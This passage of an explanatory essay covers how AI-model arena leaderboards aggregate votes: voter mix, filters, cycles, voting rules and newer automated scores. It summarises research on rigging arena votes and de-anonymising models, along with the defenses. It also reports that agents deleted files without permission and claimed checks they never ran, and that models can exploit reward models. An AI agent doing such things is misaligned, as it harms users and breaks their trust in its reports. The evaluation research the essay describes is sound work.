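Some evidence suggests that old votes remain informative for a while. When Chen and colleagues followed pairs of unchanged models through the first seven and a half months of 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by 0.00 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. A steady drift of more than about 2 points over the whole period is therefore unlikely. But this is an average over many pairs, so some could have moved up and others down, as Old and New would. It also can't show how a 2023 model would do on 2026 prompts.

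Opponents also get stronger over time. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model in the battles of August 2024 would score about 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023, a gap of 220 rating points in 15 months. The fit adjusts for stronger opponents, but it can compare the oldest and newest models only through long chains of votes, and errors can add up along those chains.

### Who votes and what they ask

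An arena draws its voters from whoever visits, rather than selecting them as a pollster would, and visitors can choose not to vote. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the data therefore reflect both who uses Arena and who chooses to vote.

Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 60 percent of the time, and everyone else prefers B 60 percent of the time. If programmers cast 80 percent of the votes, A wins 56 percent of the comparisons and leads by 42 rating points. A and B would have equal ratings if the votes were split evenly between the two groups, but collecting more votes from the same mix of voters would not remove A's lead.

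*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes Arena's voters as disproportionately developers, though no one has published a census of them. In one public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena's software also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out questions about long documents.

The mix of voters can change quickly when a popular model arrives. In August 2025, people came to Arena to try Google's image generator "nano-banana", and many asked for images from models that could only produce text. Arena had to filter these requests out of its text and vision rankings.

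Chen and colleagues found that voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Voters were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models for each month later they arrived. New arrivals alone can therefore narrow the gaps between models on a leaderboard that counts a rejection of both answers as a half-win for each model.

### Arena's filters

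Arena removes some votes before fitting the ratings. These are the main filters in its changelog:

| Filter | Announced | What it removes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | July 2025 | Most copies of the most common 0.5 percent of prompts | About 10% |
| Identity questions | July 2025 | Conversations in which a user tries to find out which model is answering | Under 4% |
| Image requests | September 2025 | Requests for pictures from models that can't produce them | Not published |
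| Unusual voters | September 2025 | Votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns | Not published |
| Self-comparisons | October 2025 | Battles between two copies of one model | Very small |

The first two are improved versions of older filters. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently. Rankings barely moved, although scores shifted more on leaderboards with few votes.

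The duplicate filter finds repeated prompts by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each prompt. Ordinary hashes match only identical text, so slightly reworded copies of a popular riddle probably get through. The filter still reduces the advantage of a company that has trained on last month's most common prompts.

The filter for unusual voters is harder to judge because Arena hasn't published the test or the number of people affected. Arena says the filter removes people who vote arbitrarily, but someone who always prefers the shorter answer, or who dislikes the model most people like, also has an unusual voting pattern. Removing such people would make the remaining votes agree more and widen the gaps between ratings, without making the votes more accurate. Publishing the ratings with and without the filter would show whether it changes them.

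### Careless and organized voting

Careless votes mostly shrink the gaps between models. If 10 percent of voters click at random, a true lead of 100 points will look like 90. All the gaps shrink by about the same proportion, so the ranking should stay the same if the random clicks are spread evenly across models. Chance can still reorder models that are close together. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* cites an analysis in which replacing 10 percent of votes with random ones moved models by up to five ranks.

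Organized voting does more damage per vote because all the votes push ratings in the same direction. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred manipulated votes, among about 1.7 million, could significantly change the top of the ranking. A leaderboard's safety depends more on how many votes each model has than on the total. If a model has won half of its votes, 100 extra wins against equally rated opponents add 11 points to its rating when it has 3,000 votes, but only about a third of a point when it has 100,000. New models have the fewest votes, so they are the most exposed, and they also attract the most attention.

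Hiding the models' names gives limited protection against manipulation. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer more than 95 percent of the time. The researchers worked with Arena's developers to add defenses to its existing bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote, and detection of malicious users. The paper concludes that the added defenses make an attack substantially more expensive. Requiring voters to log in would help further but would drive away some honest voters.

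These studies show what an attacker could do to an arena with weak defenses, but not that anyone has moved Arena's rankings this way. Outsiders can't easily check, because Arena removes suspicious votes before it releases any data.

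## What a single rating leaves out

One rating per model can describe an arena's votes badly even if the votes are honest, plentiful and evenly sampled. Ratings place all the models on a single scale, which people's preferences don't always fit.

### Cycles

Suppose three models meet equally often, and the model in each row wins this share of its votes:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
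| A | – | 60% | 40% |
| B | 40% | – | 60% |
| C | 60% | 40% | – |

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by the same margin. With 100 votes per pair, each model wins 100 of its 200 votes, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same rating and predicts an even split for every pair. Someone choosing only between A and B should pick A, but the two ratings would be equal.

Nobody has to be irrational for this to happen. Suppose the prompts fall equally into three kinds, and within each kind the better model wins 80 percent of the time:

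| Prompts | Best to worst | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A, B, C | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Writing | B, C, A | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Facts | C, A, B | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| All | no order | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Each kind of prompt has a clear ranking, and the cycle appears only when the votes are pooled. The same cycle appears if the rows are three groups of voters. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

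Cycles can also occur when measurements take the place of voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated six metrics, including accuracy, running time and output length, as voters choosing between AI models on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, and found a cycle in 51 of them. This criterion was easy to meet, because a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle under any three of the six metrics.

### Testing for cycles

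Rating models rule out more than cycles. As noted earlier, if A at least breaks even with B, and B with C, they require that

P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C)

Statisticians call this condition strong stochastic transitivity. The weak version requires only that A win at least half its votes against C.

The three models from the section on wins and losses violate the strong condition but not the weak one. A beat B by 40 votes to 30 and B beat C by 42 to 28, so under the strong condition A should win at least 60 percent of its votes against C, but A and C split evenly. Chance could explain this. The true win rates could satisfy the strong condition if B were slightly stronger than A, and A slightly stronger than C. Two nearly equal models would split 70 votes at least as unevenly as 40 to 30 about 28 percent of the time.

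Formal tests work in much the same way. A likelihood-ratio test, such as the one in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026), compares how probable the votes are under the best-fitting transitive win rates with how probable they are under unrestricted ones. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead measures how far the data fall short of strong transitivity, then simulates how large a shortfall chance would produce if strong transitivity held. It found significant violations in every dataset for every AI model it tested, but the data were choices the AI models made, not human votes about them.

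The evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence for its least certain pair. The 60 percent cycle above disappears if one of its pairs is actually about even, and with 100 votes, an even pair splits at least as lopsidedly as 60 to 40 about 6 percent of the time. Apparent cycles are also common among closely matched models. Three pairs have eight possible sets of winners, two of which form cycles, so about a quarter of all trios of equally good models will show a cycle by chance. If Arena's top fifteen models were equally good, about 114 of their 455 trios would look cyclic.

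There is little evidence of real cycles in human votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model selected from an early Chatbot Arena dataset, so no cycle among those models could include GPT-4. The votes did violate stronger conditions, including the condition that all the models fit into one consistent order. But the dataset has 33,000 conversations and 20 models, an average of about 174 votes per pair including ties, and chance would produce some violations in a sample that small.

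*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analyzed the same dataset. One of its methods, which treats the choice of model as a two-player game, found a cycle among GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and ChatGLM-6B. Three other voting methods ranked them in that order. All three models were in the lower half of the ranking, and a cycle among a few closely matched models could easily arise by chance.

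### Separating ratings from cycles

Jiang and colleagues introduced HodgeRank in 2011 to measure how much of a set of comparisons a rating can explain. It fits ratings to the average signed margins by least squares and treats the remainder as inconsistency.

The earlier least-squares example gave A, B and C ratings of 0.15, 0.05 and −0.20. If ratings explained everything, the margins from A to B, B to C and back to A would add up to zero. They add up to 0.15 + 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.15, and least squares spreads this equally over the three pairs:

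| Pair | Average margin | Explained by ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B over C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C over A | −0.30 | −0.35 | 0.05 |

The squares of the margins add up to 0.2025. The ratings account for 0.195 of that, or 96 percent, and the cycle accounts for the other 4 percent. In the cycle of 60 percent win rates, the ratings would account for none of the total.

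The remainder also includes random error. If each pair had 100 votes, with margins as spread out as in the running example, the standard error of the 0.05 would be about 0.07, so this cycle could easily be due to chance. When some pairs have no votes, HodgeRank also separates inconsistencies within trios from those that appear only around longer loops, such as A to B to C to D and back to A.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looked for the cyclic part of real human votes. It started with 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Ratings for 32 models have only 31 independent differences, so the other 43 of the data's 74 dimensions can contain only cycles and noise. The paper cautions that pooling different prompts and voters can itself create cycles, as in the example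 above, and that the platform chose which pairs to show.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a cyclic part to the Bradley-Terry model. This could improve predictions for particular pairs, but a leaderboard still has to put the models in order. Readers could better judge how far to trust that order if the leaderboard published the share of variation that the ratings explain, along with the share expected from noise.

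### Borda and Copeland

Voting theorists have rules for ranking options without a rating model. The Borda count ranks models by their average win rate. Copeland's rule gives each model one point for every opponent it beats in a majority of votes and half a point for an even split.

Copeland always puts a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other, in first place. Borda guarantees only that such a model finishes above average, but it accounts for the size of each win. Copeland counts a 51 percent win the same as a 90 percent win, so a few votes in a close pair can lower a model's Copeland score by a whole point.

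The two rules also respond differently to near-copies. Suppose P beats Q 70 percent of the time and R 60 percent, and Q beats R 85 percent. Then R's developer adds a near-copy that ties with R and does equally well against everyone else:

| Model | Borda before | Borda after | Copeland before | Copeland after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 65% | 63% | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 58% | 67% | 1 | 2 |
| R | 28% | 35% | 0 | 0.5 |
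| Copy of R | – | 35% | – | 0.5 |

Q overtakes P under Borda because Q beats R especially often, and R now counts twice. With the same number of votes for each pair, the Bradley-Terry ranking reverses too. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, adding the copy would not change the ranking. But the model predicts that P, which initially ranked above Q, would beat R more often than Q does, and in this example it beats R less often.

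Copeland handles this example, but near-copies can change its ranking in some cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one point. Adding a near-copy of B that ties with B gives A two points, B and its copy 1.5 each, and C one. Ranked Pairs and Schulze avoid this problem, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* found that the rankings these two rules gave early Chatbot Arena models were mostly consistent with Elo.

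Any of these rules would be hard to apply directly to Arena's data because many pairs of models have few votes or none. Bradley-Terry can estimate preferences for those pairs, but it assumes that preferences are transitive.

### Opposite tastes

Suppose one model gives short answers, one gives long answers, and a third gives medium-length answers. Half the voters rate the short-answer model 200 points above the medium one, and the medium one 200 points above the long-answer model. The other half rate them in the reverse order, with the same gaps.

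When the arena pools the votes, they split evenly on every pair, so all three models get the same rating. Yet each voter would choose their favorite over their least favorite 91 percent of the time. The equal ratings also don't show that the middle model is nobody's last choice, which would matter to a company buying one model for all its staff.

The vote totals would look the same if everyone had clicked at random. Repeated votes can reveal the difference, because a person who compared the short and long models twice would choose the same one both times 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under random clicking.

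A mixture model gives each group its own ratings:

P(A beats B) = sum over groups of: group's share × P(A beats B in that group)

The probabilities on the right come from each group's Bradley-Terry formula. An analyst who knows which group each person belongs to can fit each group separately. Otherwise the analyst has to infer the groups from the votes, and Fang and colleagues describe such mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze". This is even harder when there are few votes per person.

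### Rankings for individual users

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each user. It used an early Chatbot Arena dataset of human votes on 20 models, keeping only the 115 of 13,383 users who had voted at least 25 times. These users had submitted an average of 59 different prompts each. The paper calculated Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings from each user's votes, then compared that user's ranking with the overall one, using only the models the user had judged.

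| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the overall ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Lowest and highest | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Users with a correlation below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |

Gârbacea and colleagues have too few votes to support their strong conclusion that a global leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. They also test the correlations against zero rather than against the values a person with average tastes would produce by chance.

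When a user casts 59 votes on 20 models, each model appears in about six of them. The formula in the section on weighted votes gives each rating a standard error of at least 2/√6 in log-odds, or about 140 points. Suppose the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points. Even if the user agreed perfectly with the crowd, the expected correlation between the user's ratings and the true ratings would be only about 0.6. With 25 votes, it would be about 0.4. Shared tastes and small samples would therefore produce roughly the Elo result of 0.43.

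Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry gave a different result from Elo because it is more sensitive to individual preferences, but Elo ratings based on the same votes were clearly linked to the overall ranking. A likelier cause is that the Bradley-Terry fits failed because there were so few votes. Many models would have won or lost every comparison, and some groups of models would have had no votes connecting them, so the ratings of one group relative to another would have been arbitrary.

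The researchers also predicted each user's ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. This reduced the average error by 35 percent for Elo and 12 percent for Bradley-Terry, compared with predicting the average ratings for every user. However, they tested the prediction model on the same 18 users whose results they had used to choose its design, which tends to exaggerate the improvement.

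Different models probably suit different people. To measure how much preferences differ, a study could replace each user's votes with other people's votes on the same pairs and recalculate the correlations. Only the amount by which the real correlations are lower than the recalculated ones would be evidence of personal taste.

### Ratings for particular prompts

Part of what looks like personal taste may come from differences in the prompts people write. In the three-way cycle above, someone who asks only about code would prefer A and someone who asks only for writing would prefer B, even if they would judge every answer the same way.

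Separate ratings for code, writing and facts would remove that cycle. The Prompt-to-Leaderboard system from the section on ties goes further and predicts a set of ratings for each prompt. Few prompts have more than one vote, so the ratings for a new prompt depend on how well the system identifies similar earlier prompts. Dividing the votes also makes the ratings less precise. With three categories of equal size, each standard error is about 1.7 times as large as in a pooled fit.

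*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) also takes the prompt into account but doesn't assume that Bradley-Terry describes the votes. It can use an AI judge to predict preferences without assuming that the judge is accurate.

### How reliable is each rater?

Ordinary ratings count every voter equally, but some people pay more attention than others. One method, Crowd-BT, dates from 2013 and gives each rater a probability of reporting the true preference instead of its opposite. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, argue that AI judges rarely flip their answers like this and differ more in how well they notice small differences. They multiply the rating gap by a sensitivity, γ, for each judge:

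P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(u_A − u_B)))

The two approaches can look alike for close models but differ for distant ones:

| Rater | Prefers a model 100 points ahead | Prefers a model 800 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 64% | 99% |
| Reports the opposite 20% of the time | 58% | 79% |
| Half the usual sensitivity | 57% | 91% |

Xu and colleagues estimate the models' ratings and the judges' sensitivities together, without an answer key. In one panel of eight AI judges, the sensitivities ranged from 0.05, which is close to guessing, to 3.5. The fit gives little weight to a judge whose sensitivity is near zero, because that judge's choices barely depend on the ratings.

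They also had ten AI judges assess conversations from Chatbot Arena and compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. The correlation was 0.970 when all judges counted equally and 0.996 when each judge's sensitivity was estimated. GPT-4 moved from third to first, but its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003 in log-odds, with intervals of about ±0.21 around both ratings.

Xu and colleagues report that these intervals were 5 percent narrower on average than with equal weights. The comparison is misleading because the gap between the best and worst models shrank by 32 percent, so the intervals became wider relative to that gap.

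A low γ means that a judge's choices don't follow the shared ranking, which is true of a careless judge but also of an expert who disagrees with a less informed majority. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of three judges comparing code. Answer A is correct but terse, while B is polished but has a fatal bug. The coding expert prefers A 62 percent of the time, and the two general judges prefer it 15 percent of the time. When the votes are pooled, A wins 31 percent of them, and collecting more votes makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

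Changing the judges' sensitivities can't fix this, because all three would still share one ranking. Yu and colleagues add a term for disagreements that follow a pattern, such as a preference for correct code over polish, and report the consensus and each judge's ranking separately. But the consensus in their example still puts the buggy answer first. People still have to decide whose opinion matters, even though a statistical model can show that the expert disagrees.

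Both methods need many judgments from each rater, so they suit panels of experts or AI judges better than an arena with casual visitors. On a public arena, the methods could also give less weight to people with unusual tastes, as could Arena's existing filter for unusual voters.

### Arena's newer scores

In 2026, Arena added several scores that don't come directly from votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) gives these launch dates:

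| Score | Launched | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Arena | June 4 | How well an agent completes real tasks |
| Factuality | July 14 | Whether claims in answers are true, combined with human votes |
| AutoEval | July 30 | Which answers a reward model expects people to prefer |
| Alignment Index | October 8 | Unauthorized actions and certain false claims by agents |

Agent Arena assigns each session to one randomly chosen AI model rather than showing people two answers. The model plans the work and calls tools such as web search. Its score is its average outcome minus the average for all models (Arena, 2026). If three models complete 70, 60 and 50 percent of tasks, their scores are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Adding a fourth that completes 80 percent raises the average from 60 to 65 and lowers each of the other three scores by 5 points, without changing the gaps between them.

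The original version had five signals. In its guide, updated on November 18, Arena (2026) lists four, which count equally:

- Task completion depends on whether users confirm that the agent has finished the job.
- Praise versus complaint compares positive and negative comments.
- Steerability measures how well the agent responds to corrections.
- Bash reliability measures mistakes in the commands that the agent runs on a computer.

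These signals cover hours of work, including mistakes that a person comparing two finished answers might never see. Random assignment also stops a model from looking good because it attracts easy tasks. But it doesn't correct for differences in how people react afterward. If disappointed users close the page without clicking, and tasks without a click don't count, a poor model will look better than it is.

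The scores also depend on how Arena defines each signal. Steerability originally counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a correction. An agent that needed 20 corrections and handled 15 of them well would have scored 75 percent, while one that needed two and handled one well would have scored 50 percent. Arena changed the definition on September 30 to include every turn it could judge, so that getting things right the first time counts. In October it began using an AI judge to decide which commands had failed because of the agent, after its earlier rules flagged some correct tests as failures.

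Combining signals into one rating can change the order of the models. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for November 22 covered 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points overall but was second on task completion, behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was third overall. The typical task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet, so a buyer who cares mainly about finished work might reasonably choose Sonnet. The 107 points don't come from a Bradley-Terry fit, so they don't imply a 65 percent chance of winning.

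Users can also approve work that an agent only claimed to have finished. The Alignment Index covers such false claims, actions beyond what the user allowed, and cases where the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts. At launch, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found agents that had deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

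### Factual accuracy

The factuality ranking accounts for errors that voters miss. AI search agents estimate the probability that each checkable claim in an answer is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win, so this ranking uses margins even though Arena's voters can't give them. The fit then combines these results with human votes, with a default weight of 25 percent for factuality.

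Suppose A wins 60 percent of human votes against B but only 40 percent of the factuality comparisons. If each set is averaged separately and the human votes get 75 percent of the weight, the combined result is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 percent, and A's rating lead falls from 70 points to 35.

Arena checked more than 2 million claims and found only a weak positive correlation between models' factuality and preference scores. This suggests that votes are a poor guide to which of today's models make fewer false claims, though the finding relies on AI fact-checkers. The factuality scoring also favors caution. An answer with one true claim beats an answer with nine true claims and one false one, even if the second is more useful. An answer without checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one. Arena relies on human votes to penalize unhelpful answers.

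### Predicted votes

AutoEval replaces new human votes with predictions from a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of past votes. To rate a new AI model, Arena has it answer prompts from earlier comparisons. The reward model scores each new answer and an existing answer to the same prompt, and Arena converts the difference in scores into a probability that a person would prefer the new answer. It then feeds these probabilities into its usual ranking method, together with the human votes for other models, and gets a ranking in under an hour.

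Arena tested this on AI models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained on data up to the end of that month. The predicted and live rankings had a correlation above 0.98. AutoEval identified the better of two models more than 90 percent of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. AutoEval is therefore good at placing a new model quickly, but these results don't show that it could identify the better of two models 7 points apart, which was the gap between Arena's top two text models in November.

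AutoEval is meant to measure the same thing as a vote, unlike the agent and factuality scores. If voters favor long answers or trust irrelevant citations, an accurate reward model will also score such answers higher. Developers can also train their models to score well on a reward model. Arena did something similar when it used 5 million votes and explicit quality criteria to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev, which then reached second place on Arena's live leaderboard. People did prefer the new images, but an automatic score can't be the only check on a model trained to raise it, because the model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.
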